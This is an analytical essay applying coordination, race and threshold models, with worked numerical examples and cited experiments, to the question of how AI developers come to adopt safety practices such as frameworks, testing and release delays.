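A practice can be better for everyone if all firms adopt it but leave a firm worse off if its neighbours don't. The less risky practice is the one a firm would choose if it thought each neighbour was equally likely to use either. Following both practices at once matters more when the better practice is not the less risky one.

Goyal and Janssen give an example of 100 researchers in a line who choose between two electronic networks. The first ten subscribe to the better network and the other 90 to the safer one. Two users of the better network each gain 10 when they deal with each other, and two users of the safer one each gain 8. When users of different networks meet, the user of the better network gets 4 and the other gets 7. Each researcher is equally likely to meet any of the two people on either side.

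If a second subscription costs less than 0.5, the better network takes over. At a cost of 1, only the two researchers at the border subscribe to both, and the networks coexist. Above 2, nobody pays for both and the safer network takes over. A cheap second subscription helps the better network spread because researchers can try it without losing touch with neighbours who have not joined it.

The outcome changes if each researcher is equally likely to meet anyone in the population. The better network then wins if the second subscription costs less than about 0.3. Otherwise the safer one wins, and no mixture of the two lasts. If 90 of the researchers had started on the better network, it would have won at any cost, whereas among neighbours on a line the starting numbers would have made no difference. For safety practices, this suggests that the share of firms that have already adopted a practice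 matters most where nearly all firms deal with one another, and that the cost of following two practices at once matters more where each firm deals with only a few others.

Oyama and Takahashi (2015), in *Contagion and Uninvadability in Local Interaction Games*, extend the result to all networks. The better practice (A) can spread from a small group if following both practices reduces a firm's payoff only slightly, and the less risky one (B) can if the reduction is large. For reductions in between, each can spread in some networks. In the numerical example from the paper's earlier version, two A users who deal with each other gain 11 each, and two B users gain 10 each. When an A user deals with a B user, the A user gets nothing and the B user gets 3. The intermediate range then runs from about 1.7 to 2.1 per dealing. Without the option of following both, A could not spread from a small group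 in any network. This is the strongest theoretical case for encouraging dual practice, but it applies only where a firm that adopts the common practice alone would lose a lot.

### Finite networks and firms that follow neither

A real industry has a limited number of firms, and some have many more contacts than others. Choi and Yu (2019), in *Diffusion of innovations in finite networks*, calculated the highest *q* at which A would still spread from a single committed adopter to every firm. Without dual practice, this is 1/Δ in a network where every firm has Δ neighbours. If each firm has eight neighbours, A would have to be worth more than seven times as much as B.

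Dual practice makes a real difference only if its cost, *c*, is below both (Δ − 1)*q* and 1 − *q*. These limits come from the choice facing a neighbour of the first firm to adopt A. If that neighbour has eight neighbours of its own and *q* = 0.4, it gains 0.6 from A, 2.8 from B and 3.4 − *c* from both, so it follows both if *c* is below 0.6. After that, A may spread to every firm, or the industry may settle into a mixture of firms that use A, B or both.

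In most of the networks that Choi and Yu tried, lowering the cost of following both practices helped A spread. The exception was a network where every firm has the same number of neighbours, chosen at random. There, at costs just below 1 − *q*, the option of following both slightly protected B. A spread more easily where a firm's neighbours also dealt with one another, because shared contacts give a firm several adopters among its neighbours. The resistance that Morris found in close-knit groups is a separate effect, which arises because a group with few outside contacts may never meet an adopter.

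All these models assume that every firm follows at least one practice. *Unstable diffusion in social networks* (Kobayashi, Ogisu and Onaga, 2021) adds the option of following neither, which many AI developers seem to have chosen. Each practice has a cost of *c* per neighbour, and A has a benefit of *a* for each neighbour that also follows it. A firm prefers A alone to neither practice only if the share of its neighbours that follow A is above *c*/*a*. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, that share is one third, the same tipping point as in the first coordination game.

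Firms may then give up both practices even when they would all be better off with both. Suppose each practice costs a firm 1 per neighbour and brings it 1.5 for each neighbour that also follows it, and that each neighbour follows either both practices or neither. If all the neighbours follow both, a firm that does the same gains 1 per neighbour. If only half do, it loses an average of 0.5 per neighbour by following both and 0.25 by following one. A firm does best to follow neither unless more than two thirds of its neighbours follow both. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, following neither is the less risky choice when each practice brings less than twice its cost and the two together bring less than four times the cost of one.

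Firms in this model can also drop a practice after adopting it, because they reconsider as their neighbours change. A practice may spread widely and then give way to the other one. If the two practices are close substitutes, early chance events can decide which one dominates, even if both are equally attractive. Making it more expensive to follow both practices, in order to push firms toward the common one, could therefore lead some firms to drop both, a risk that the line model leaves out.

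### One company with two policies

In December 2025 Anthropic added a second policy on severe risks, the Frontier Compliance Framework, alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The new policy is meant to comply with California's SB 53 and other rules, and it covers different risks from the voluntary one. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes the voluntary policy as the company's view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

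| Risk | Thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear threats | Not listed | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Not listed | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Yes |
| Loss of control | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Sabotage and loss of control |
| Automated research, including AI development | Yes | Not listed |

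If the compliance document is A and the house policy is B, Anthropic is a dual firm. So far it looks more like a buffer than a bridge, because it updated the house policy two months after publishing the compliance document and still presents that policy as a model for the industry. A bridge firm would drop its old practice once everyone it dealt with could use the new one.

The comparison is loose, though. SB 53 requires a developer of Anthropic's size to publish a framework, so the compliance document is little evidence of whether the firm gains from a common format. The house policy also has a use besides communication, because it sets thresholds for automated research that the compliance framework does not list. And the models rest on the assumption that A is the better practice. If a house policy is stricter than the law, dropping it would make the format more uniform but could make the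 developer less careful.

A buffer would also need a developer to protect, most likely a smaller frontier developer that SB 53 does not require to publish a framework. If large companies, auditors and customers keep accepting voluntary policies, that developer has less reason to write a document in the legal format. The effect would be weaker than on the line, where all B users share one practice, because voluntary policies differ between companies. Anthropic's ability to work with its own policy doesn't guarantee that it can easily use a start-up's.

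What these exempt developers do would be the best evidence. If those that deal with dual firms voluntarily start publishing frameworks in the legal format, dual practice is probably working as a bridge. If they keep their own formats and lose no customers or partners over it, the buffer explanation becomes more likely. The large developers' documents would also help, because a company that shortens its house policy, or replaces parts of it with references to the compliance framework, is moving toward the common practice.

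The survival of a second policy is more informative if maintaining it costs extra. If the same tests and staff supply both policies, a developer could keep the older one for years out of habit. If a developer pays for separate tests or reviews to maintain its house policy, it presumably has readers who still rely on that policy, or it values the extra protection for its own sake.

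## Is adopting safety practices a coordination problem or a race?

The diffusion models assume that a firm gains by doing what its partners do. That is reasonable for a reporting format, but safety work can also slow a firm down and let its rivals reach customers first. As in the free-rider problem described at the beginning, a developer might prefer that every other firm test carefully while it does not, because careful rivals are easier to beat.

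AI developers have some reason to be careful even when they compete. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that a company certain to be first would invest in safety because safer systems sell better and cause fewer costly accidents. Competition can push investment below that level. How far it falls depends on how much a company gains by moving faster and who bears the risk.

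### A race between safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers that each need a certain number of steps to dominate a field of AI. A safe developer takes one step per round and pays a small cost for its precautions. An unsafe developer skips them and takes *s* steps per round, where *s* is above 1. The first to finish wins a large prize, and if both finish together, they split it. An unsafe developer also has a probability *p*<sub>r</sub> of a setback that wipes out its gains. The researchers placed such developers in a population whose members tend to copy whoever does better, and calculated which behaviour becomes common.

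In a short race, the prize is so much larger than what the firms earn along the way that those earnings can be ignored. Let a safe firm's average gain per round be 1 against another safe firm. It gains nothing against an unsafe firm. An unsafe firm finishes *s* times as fast, which multiplies its gain per round by *s*. Its expected gain per round is 2*s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) against a safe firm, because it wins the whole prize, and *s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) against another unsafe firm.

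The firms do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1 is greater than *s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>), which means

*p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/*s*

Safe behaviour becomes the more common one when it does better against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This requires 1 + 0 to be greater than 3*s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>), or

*p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the outcome changes at setback risks of about 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, firms gain more if they all skip the precautions, and they do skip them. Above 0.78, an unsafe firm endangers itself so much that safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Between the two, firms would all be better off if they were all safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Han and colleagues conclude that only this middle range needs regulation.

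The middle region, though, contains two different games. A firm whose rivals are all safe gains by becoming unsafe only if 2*s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) is above 1, which means *p*<sub>r</sub> must be below 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67 here. This boundary between the two games follows from the payoffs but is not one of the paper's results.

| Risk of a setback | Unsafe firm's gain against a safe rival | Unsafe firm's gain against an unsafe rival | Kind of problem |
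|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | None for the firms, which all gain from skipping precautions |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Free-rider problem |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Coordination problem in which unsafe behaviour spreads |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Coordination problem in which safe behaviour spreads |

Whether adopting safety practices is a race or a coordination problem depends on how much risk a careless firm brings on itself. If cutting corners carries a 0.5 chance of losing its gains, a firm with careful rivals raises its gain from 1 to 1.5 by doing so, and a promise that the others will be careful only makes this more tempting. At a risk of 0.7, cutting corners would lower its gain from 1 to 0.9, so it would stay safe if it trusted its rivals to do the same. Fines or lawsuits that raised this risk from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore turn the race into a coordination problem. They would not be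 enough to make safe behaviour spread, because a firm unsure of its rivals would still do better by being unsafe.

The dilemma remains even when precautions cause little delay. If unsafe firms are only 1.1 times as fast as safe ones, the free-rider problem still exists for risks between 0.09 and 0.55, because even a slight lead wins the entire prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, criticises this focus on winner-takes-all races. Several AI products may coexist, and companies may have reason to cooperate on shared safety benchmarks or on finding flaws in their systems. A short delay loses a firm much less income in a market where the second to finish still earns well. Most smaller developers are probably closer to this situation, since they can't expect to finish first.

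The boundaries also apply only to short races. Han and colleagues find that unsafe behaviour becomes rare when the prize is so distant that regular earnings matter more, unless the risk of a setback and the chance of being caught are both low.

A more serious limitation is that "better off" refers only to the developers. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a setback harms rivals and got similar results, but neither version counts effects on the public. If the setback is a pandemic instead of a lost investment, a risk of 0.2 is not acceptable just because the developers are better off.

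### What a pledge can change

Later work by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), lets the two developers agree beforehand to be safe. The agreement holds only if both sign. A firm that refuses can race without penalty, while one that signs and then cuts corners can face a sanction. In the middle region, the most successful signatories take precautions if the other firm also signs and race if it doesn't.

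The earlier numbers show why this works. At a risk of 0.5, two honest signatories gain 1 each. A signatory that meets a refuser races, and both gain 0.75. The refuser can no longer profit from the other firm's care and never gains more than 0.75 against such a signatory, so signing is at least as good as refusing, apart from any small loss from making the pledge.

Firms that break a safety pledge can still win the race unless the sanction works. In the simulations, a wronged firm could slow a cheat from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5, but doing so also slowed the wronged firm. If punishing slows the honest firm by 0.3 steps per round, it continues at 0.7 and wins. If punishing slows it by a full step, it stops and the cheat wins. Han and colleagues found that pledges reduced unsafe behaviour in much of the middle region, but that some firms signed and then cheated when punishment was inefficient.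 The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the sanction.

AI developers' voluntary pledges lack this mechanism. The Seoul pledge, for example, contained no penalty for signatories that never published a framework. The model also has only two firms in each race. With ten competitors, one firm's refusal to sign could give the other nine a reason to drop their precautions, so a pledge among many firms is likely to be more fragile than in the simulations.

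### People who played the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with their share of Unsafe choices to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

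Suppose that players must choose either Safe or Unsafe for the whole game, which lasts nine rounds on average. Two safe players expect 59 points each. If one of them switches to Unsafe, it expects 121.6 points multiplied by its chance of avoiding the setback, so it gains nothing by switching if the maximum risk is at least 0.515. Two unsafe players expect 68 points each, multiplied by the same chance, and one that switches to Safe expects 5.4, so neither gains by switching if the maximum risk is at most 0.921. Between 0.515 and 0.921, all-safe and all-unsafe are both stable, as in a coordination game. Between about 0.13 and 0.515, the players face a free-rider problem, because both do better if both are safe, but each gains by switching to Unsafe.

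This range disappears when players can react to each other. A player who chooses Unsafe once and then copies a safe rival finishes half a step ahead, with very little risk, so always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium at the risk levels in the experiment. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium among the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han considered is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move.

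From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but people were not. A separate test of participants' attitudes to risk also did not predict their choices. The two-strategy calculation may explain why the 60% and 90% groups did not differ, because both values lie in the range where either outcome is stable.

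When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players responded to their rival's last choice. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the link with position was barely significant in one of the two fullest analyses (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates were in the opposite direction. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data and again found that the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. Only 5.6% of participants fitted a pattern of catching up. Winners chose Unsafe 16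 percentage points more often than losers, though partly because Unsafe moves a player forward faster.

A smaller developer trying to catch up may be tempted to drop tests or shorten delays, and probably more so when it sees the leaders cutting corners. There is better evidence for the effect of seeing leaders cut corners than for the effect of trying to catch up. If the former also applies to companies, a leader that visibly weakens its precautions could influence smaller firms even if none of them could overtake it.

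The experiment's result may not carry over to AI developers, because people playing for points over about ten rounds have no boards, customers or regulators to answer to. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without competition. The game also made catching up easier than it is for most companies. A player one step behind could draw level in two rounds, but a developer short of computing power would still be short of it after skipping a month of tests. Finally, only winners could suffer a setback, whereas a smaller developer's model can help someone build a weapon even if it isn't the best on the market.

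### When firms can slow down together

Two theory papers from autumn 2026 examine whether competing firms could slow down to let safety research catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' full speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster occurs, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

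The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which the paper summarises as a constant hazard, λ.

| Danger of racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. The gap between them, (1 − *g*)β, exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. Without that harm, the limits would coincide and firms could not get stuck in a race that both would rather avoid. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain.

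Pacing does not require every firm to slow down. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the firm that is behind always develops at full speed. The leader may wait for it to catch up, and once they are level, both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. A smaller developer that hurries to catch up may therefore still be cooperating. The arrangement depends on the leader being willing to wait, which it will not be if safety knowledge is too far behind.

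Whether pacing lasts also depends on how much firms can see of each other's progress. A company that hides new abilities until it releases a model can race unnoticed and keep the lead it has built. When this is possible, pacing lasts at intermediate levels of danger only if the delay between development and release is short enough. Reporting internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator who works within the company, makes this kind of cheating less attractive.

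In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. Gan models three labs that each decide how much of their computing power to use to make their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

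Slowing down gives safety research more time, which reduces the cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period. Acting together, the three labs would accept another month of delay if it lowered this hazard by 0.0025. A lab acting alone would require a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, because it ignores the other labs' losses and does not want to fall behind.

| Arrangement | Risk of catastrophe |
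|---|---|
| All labs race and spend 5% of computing power on safety | 75.0% |
| One lab almost stops capability research | 57% |
| All labs race but must spend 25% on safety | 53.6% |
| A common limit on capability research, with 5% on safety | 5.8% |
| A common limit on capability research, with 25% on safety | 4.1% |

In Gan's model, requiring more safety work reduces the risk, but the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves none for customers. They can do this only because the model leaves income from customers out of their payoffs, so real companies would probably speed up less. Even if the labs had stayed at 50%, interpolating between the paper's results suggests that the risk would still be about 46%, so most of the remaining risk comes from the original speed of the race rather than the labs' response to the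 rule.

When one of the model's three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common limit, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction that would come from binding all three labs to the limit. A smaller developer acting alone would presumably achieve even less, since each lab in the model is a third of the industry. The common limit is also extreme, allowing just 0.06% of computing power for capability research and stretching development from 18 months to 69.

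The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the percentages are not forecasts. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, a common limit lowers it to 3.8%, so coordination still helps, but there is less risk for it to prevent.

The two papers differ on voluntary restraint mainly because the labs in Gan's model choose a speed once and never react to one another. Each would gain by breaking a joint promise to slow down, so the promise cannot hold. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch their rivals and resume racing if one cheats. Real developers can also change course, but they see only part of what their competitors do, so sustaining voluntary restraint probably requires much more disclosure than they now provide.

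### Which practices smaller firms should adopt first

Adopting some safety practices resembles a race more than adopting others does. A simple way to sort practices is by whether a firm would adopt them if none of its rivals had, and whether it would if all of them had. This sorting and the predictions do not come from the race papers.

| Practice | Worth adopting if no rival has? | Worth adopting if every rival has? | Prediction for smaller developers |
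|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Yes | Yes | Common, except where a firm gives its weights away |
| Shared incident formats and test methods | Usually not | Yes | Common only where partners use them |
| Delaying releases or pausing development | No | Usually not | Rare without a binding rule |

A company that sells access to a model has good reason to protect the weights whatever its rivals do, because a thief could run the model without paying. Adopting a common format for incident reports is a coordination problem, because the format is of little use until other developers or regulators can read and compare the reports. Delaying a release is more like a race, because a firm may gain even more from hurrying when its rivals are waiting. Testing for dangerous capabilities has elements of both, since a shared method makes the results more useful, but running the tests properly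 takes time and may delay a release.

METR's counts match the predicted order at both ends, with more frameworks covering weight security than setting conditions for halting deployment or development. The framework from Cohere, one of the smaller developers, covers weight security but sets no conditions for either kind of halt. Casper and colleagues likewise found that open-weight developers reported removing harmful training data more often than staged release, which takes time.

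Still, eight of the twelve frameworks have a condition for halting development, a high number for a practice that should be rare. This is probably because firms give up almost nothing by making such a promise while the threshold is far away. DeepSeek's policy avoids much of the burden in another way, because its strictest release conditions rarely apply while the company is behind the leading closed systems. The firm that is catching up in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium behaves in much the same way.

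Smaller developers report few tests for dangerous capabilities, perhaps because their partners do not ask for the results or because the tests cost too much. Z.ai uses the CyberGym benchmark to measure ability, which fits the first explanation slightly better because customers can compare such scores without judging risk.

Signatures on broad pledges cannot settle whether adopting safety practices is a coordination problem or a race, because a company that accepts a whole list of commitments does not reveal which ones it would have adopted separately. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines one such list, eight commitments that 15 companies accepted in 2023, including sharing information about dangers and protecting their systems. The framework counts are more specific, but they also record promises, and they leave out most smaller developers.

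Moonshot's removal of cyberattack data is the clearest exception to the predictions. A pure race model would not predict that a firm gives up some capability without any sign that its rivals will do the same. If Moonshot expected to gain from removing the data, then the practice, like weight security, can benefit a firm whatever its rivals do.

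## How many firms must adopt before the rest follow?

A firm that adopts a safety practice regardless of its rivals, as Moonshot seems to have done, may also lead firms that would not have gone first to adopt it. How many follow depends on how many others must adopt before each firm will. Granovetter (1978) called this number a threshold in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to apply to any choice between two options whose advantages and drawbacks depend on how many others choose each. Applying it to AI developers is an analogy, and the firms in the examples below are invented.

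In the first coordination game, where adoption cost 1 and brought a benefit of 3*p*, every firm had a threshold of one third. Firms with different costs have different thresholds. A firm with a cost of 0.6 needs a fifth of the others to adopt, while a firm with a cost of 2.4 needs four fifths.

### How one firm's threshold can decide the outcome

Suppose ten firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The firm with threshold 0 adopts on its own. Its adoption is enough for the firm with threshold 1, those two are enough for the firm with threshold 2, and the process continues until all ten have adopted. If the firm with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first firm would still adopt, but every other firm would need at least two adopters, so adoption would stop at one firm.

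Granovetter described the general process with one equation. If *r*(*t*) is the share that has adopted by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or less, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

Adoption stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the example, the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of adopters falls from ten to one. Granovetter warns that such outcomes are poor evidence of what individuals want. An observer might conclude that nine of the firms in the second industry reject the practice, even though eight of them have the same thresholds as in the first.

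The second industry is also easy to change. If a regulator persuades one of the firms with threshold 2 to adopt early, the other follows, then the firm with threshold 3, and eventually all ten adopt. The regulator can then withdraw its support, because nine other firms have adopted, which is more than the persuaded firm's threshold of 2.

The same arithmetic applies when firms drop the practice. Suppose all ten firms in the original industry have adopted it and the firm with threshold 0 drops it for some outside reason, such as a change of owner. The firm with threshold 9 now sees only eight other adopters, so it leaves. The firm with threshold 8 then sees only seven and leaves too, and so on until no firm keeps the practice. If the firm with threshold 5 leaves first instead, the four firms with higher thresholds also leave and five adopters remain, while the departure of the firm with threshold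 9 causes no others. The industry therefore loses the most adopters when the first firm to leave is the one with the lowest threshold.

How widely thresholds vary can matter as much as their average. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is just below 12.2, about six people join. Just above that value, nearly everyone does, because enough people have low thresholds to set off the rest.

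Chance matters too, especially in a small industry. If ten firms were drawn at random from a large population with equal numbers at each threshold from 0 to 9, there would be a 48% chance that at most one would adopt. Two countries with the same mix of attitudes among potential developers could therefore end up with very different levels of adoption.

### The partial-adoption trap

Granovetter's model has only two options, so it leaves out firms that adopt a practice only in part. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) includes this third option in a model of doctors who adopt AI. One example is a tool that transcribes consultations. A full adopter reorganises appointments around the tool so that the clinic can see more patients, while a partial adopter uses it only to save time on paperwork. The clinic gains much capacity only once enough doctors have reorganised, because until then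 the booking system and the staff still work in the old way.

Let *x* be the share of full adopters and *y* the share of partial adopters. A partial adopter counts for a fraction γ of a full one, so effective adoption is

*e* = *x* + γ*y*

The shared benefit is *B*σ(*e* − *e*\*), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when effective adoption reaches the threshold *e*\*. Each full adopter receives a fraction α of this benefit. With *b* for private benefits and *c* for costs, the payoffs are:

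| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Full adoption | α*B*σ(*e* − *e*\*) + *b*<sub>full</sub> − *c*<sub>full</sub> |
| Partial adoption | *b*<sub>part</sub> − *c*<sub>part</sub> |
| No adoption | 0 |

Ercole assumes that partial adoption pays by itself, so in the long run nobody adopts nothing. The competition is then between full and partial adoption, and effective adoption becomes γ + (1 − γ)*x*. The tipping share *x*\* is the share of full adopters at which the two options pay equally:

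α*B*σ(γ + (1 − γ)*x*\* − *e*\*) = (*c*<sub>full</sub> − *c*<sub>part</sub>) + (*b*<sub>part</sub> − *b*<sub>full</sub>)

The right-hand side is the private disadvantage of full adoption, which is its extra cost plus the private benefit a firm gives up by choosing it. Above the tipping share, full adoption spreads to every firm, while below it firms shift to partial adoption.

The condition is simplest when the private disadvantage equals half of α*B*, the most that a full adopter can receive from the shared benefit. Then σ must equal one half, so effective adoption must equal *e*\*, and

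*x*\* = (*e*\* − γ) / (1 − γ)

With *e*\* = 0.6, the tipping share is 60% if partial adopters contribute nothing (γ = 0). It falls to 43% at γ = 0.3 and 20% at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.6 the trap disappears, because partial adopters alone bring the group to the threshold.

Under Ercole's printed condition, the tipping share falls steadily as γ rises, although he describes the effect as non-monotone, with a higher γ sometimes lowering the share and sometimes raising it. For any given private disadvantage, the condition fixes the level of effective adoption the group needs, *ê*. The tipping share is then *x*\* = (*ê* − γ)/(1 − γ), and its slope with respect to γ is −(1 − *ê*)/(1 − γ)², which is negative whenever *ê* is below 1. Ercole expects otherwise because partial adopters also compete with full ones, but the private disadvantage already accounts for that competition and does not depend on γ.

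The claim could still hold if a change that made partial adoption more useful to the group also made it more profitable. Among AI developers, however, one effect can occur without the other. If developers that run only some of the common tests had to state how hard they tried to draw out a model's abilities, their reports would be more useful to others, which would raise γ. A badge that customers accept in place of full testing would instead raise the private benefit of partial adoption, so more firms would have to adopt fully before the rest followed.

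### Why both outcomes can last

Suppose the most a full adopter can receive from the shared benefit is 10, the private disadvantage is 5, *e*\* is 0.6 and γ is 0.3. Let σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−10*z*)), a curve that rises fairly steeply around the threshold. If every firm adopts partially, effective adoption is 0.3. A single firm that switched to full adoption would lose 5 and gain about 0.5, so it doesn't switch. If every firm adopts fully, a firm that returned to partial adoption would avoid the disadvantage of 5 but lose about 9.8 in shared benefit, so it doesn't switch either.

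The second half of this argument holds only if the shared benefit goes to full adopters alone. That is plausible for a benefit such as auditors accepting a firm's test results, which a firm could lose by testing less. It is much less plausible for public trust in AI, which helps careless firms too. If partial adopters received the same shared benefit, a firm in a fully adopting industry would gain 5 by cutting back, and firms would abandon full adoption, as in the free-rider problem.

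The model's assumption that partial adoption is always worthwhile is also too strong for AI developers, because some firms adopt nothing, such as the Seoul signatories that never published a framework. The model is more useful for firms that have published a framework but left out the expensive parts.

For these firms, counting adopters would hide the trap, because every firm in the example has adopted the practice in some form, yet effective adoption is 30%.

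### What moves the boundary

Changes in costs and benefits move the tipping share. The following figures use the same invented example and change one quantity at a time.

| Change | Private disadvantage | Most a firm can receive | Tipping share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 43% |
| Full adoption costs 2 less | 3 | 10 | 31% |
| Stopping halfway brings 2 more | 7 | 10 | 55% |
| A firm keeps twice as much of the shared benefit | 5 | 20 | 27% |
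| A firm keeps half as much of the shared benefit | 5 | 5 | None |

In the last case, full adoption cannot persist even if every firm starts with it. A policy that lowers costs would then need to come with one that lets careful firms keep more of the value they create, for instance by giving them faster approval or cheaper insurance.

Ercole also considers a temporary subsidy that makes up the difference between full and partial adoption. In the starting case, the first full adopter would receive about 4.5, and the subsidy would shrink to zero at the tipping share. Only the firms needed to reach that share have to receive it, so concentrating the subsidy on them can achieve more than spreading the same money across the industry.

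Costs may also fall once a practice is established. In Ercole's model, the cost of full adoption declines for as long as effective adoption is above *e*\*. In the case with a tipping share of 55%, suppose outside pressure brings half the firms to full adoption. Effective adoption is then 65%, so costs start to fall, but firms also start to cut back because half is below the tipping share. If costs fall quickly enough, the tipping share drops below the current share and full adoption recovers. Otherwise the share of full adopters falls below 43%, effective adoption drops below *e*\* and costs stop falling. The next attempt is still easier, because costs never rise again in the model.

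This permanence is doubtful for safety testing. Trained staff and published test questions do outlast a failed attempt, but tests lose their value as models improve, so developers have to write harder ones. Ercole adds that a failed attempt can also do harm, because people expect less the next time if an organisation promises to share the gains and doesn't. Repeated attempts help only if costs fall fast enough to outweigh the loss of trust.

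### Experiments on changing conventions

These models show that tipping points can exist, and experiments have tested whether they occur in groups of people. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed each pair a face. The pair earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money otherwise. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always stuck to a different name.

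In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and by the end only 6% of the other members, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the group adopted the new name every time. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, and in one comparison the difference between failure and success was a single confederate.

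The result matched a model in which people choose the name that would have served them best in their last dozen or so interactions. In that model the tipping point for a large group is 24.3%, but it is lower if people remember fewer interactions and higher if they remember more. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value.

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) placed 1,020 students in 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. The students repeatedly met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Over time, one person after another came to earn more from green, until practically the whole group would have gained by switching together. But when a pair chose different colours, both paid a penalty, and the person with the rarer colour paid more. The researchers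 planted no one to start the change, so a participant had to go first and take the penalty.

If *b* is the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and *p* is the maximum penalty, the tipping point is

0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*

The tipping point is 50% when there is nothing to gain from changing, and it falls as the benefit of changing grows relative to the penalty. It is 43% when the benefit is 14% of the penalty, and 30% when the benefit is 40% of the penalty. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would change only if the tipping point was below about 35%, because above that too few people would be willing to lead.

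| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Low benefit, high penalty | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |

The prediction was right for 23 of these 24 groups. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they kept it high and even raised it, apparently to avoid the losses of a transition. This preserved a norm that nearly all of them had come to dislike.

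In further conditions, the researchers kept the tipping point at 43% but tried to change what people expected of one another. An opinion poll led to change in five of six groups, and public information about people's preferences led to change in four of six. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' later summary on VoxEU, gives the total for these two conditions as ten of twelve, not nine. Faster feedback about what others were choosing helped in only one of six groups, perhaps because it made the dominance of blue more obvious. If firms respond in the same way, a ranking that publicises how little most developers do could discourage some of them, while a survey of what they would do if others joined might encourage them.

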